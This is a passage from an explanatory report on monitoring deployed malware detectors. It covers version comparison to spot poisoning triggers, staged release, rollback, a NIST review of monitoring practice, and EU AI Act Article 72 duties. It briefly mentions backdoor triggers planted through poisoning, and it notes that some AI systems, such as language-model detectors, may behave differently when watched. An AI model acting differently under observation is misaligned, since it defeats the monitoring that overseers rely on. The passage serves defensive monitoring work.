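| New version only | 130 | 470 |
| Old version only | 10 | 289 |

Analysts can establish from 899 files that the new version catches 120 more harmful files but raises 181 more false alerts. The ten harmful files that only the old version catches are worth examining closely, because if they share an unusual combination of features, that combination could be a trigger. This check would miss a trigger that an attacker has not yet used.

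Staged release then gives the new version control of a small part of the traffic, such as 1%, before the rest. This can reveal a surge in false alarms quickly. If the false positive rate had risen to 1%, the first stage would produce about 100 false alerts a day instead of 10. Lost recall is harder to detect because the same traffic contains only about ten harmful files a day. A fall in recall from 95% to 80% would reduce true alerts from 9.5 to 8 a day on average.

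If something goes wrong, the operator can roll back to an earlier version, provided they saved its feature-extraction software, threshold and attribution references as well as the model. After a poisoning attack, the last version trained before the poisoning may be several updates old, so the operator also needs a record of which files were used to train each version. The restored detector will miss what it missed before, and any attacker who had learned to evade it could do so again.

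### Who monitors, and how often?

Most of this work has no settled procedure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, reviews the state of practice for NIST, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

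One incident can easily involve several of these. In the example, falling recall is a functionality problem, a broken feed would be an operational one, and probing is a security one. Different teams may hold the relevant records, and Rao and colleagues found that logs scattered across distributed systems are a common obstacle. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

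Participants asked how to tell when drift has made a model stale. The report also identifies missing reference labels and a lack of agreed baselines and thresholds for action. Security took up a larger share of the papers than of the workshops. The one barrier specific to security monitoring is that some AI systems may behave differently when watched. This matters little for a decision-tree malware detector but could matter for a language model used to detect malware. Participants were also unsure whether to report odd model behaviour through the same channels as ordinary software vulnerabilities.

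Who should be responsible for monitoring, and how often it should happen, remain open questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, also lists as open whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk and how to combine automatic checks with human ones. How often to monitor depends partly on how small a shift the data can reveal. In the example, the share of high-scoring files above the alert threshold fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The weekly comparison could reliably detect this drop because its limit was 0.5 points, but a daily one could reliably detect only shifts of about 1.3 points or more.

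Rao and colleagues focus on generative AI, though they consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning. Their findings are therefore better evidence of how unsettled monitoring is in general than of what antivirus companies or banks already do.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The data must allow the provider to assess whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the technical documentation must include a monitoring plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance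 with a template for the plan.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so its duties should in practice begin on the new dates.

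Many security detectors will probably never have these duties. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply. But the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 distinguish safety components from cybersecurity components and exclude AI used solely for cybersecurity from this category, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains. The exception for financial fraud detection also excludes many banks' detectors.

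These exclusions have limits. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also predate the July amendments, under which a component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A detector built into a regulated machine could therefore be high-risk if its failure could injure someone and the product meets the Act's other conditions. The employee-monitoring tool mentioned earlier could also be high-risk if the employer uses it to evaluate behaviour. Its provider would then need a monitoring plan from December 2027.
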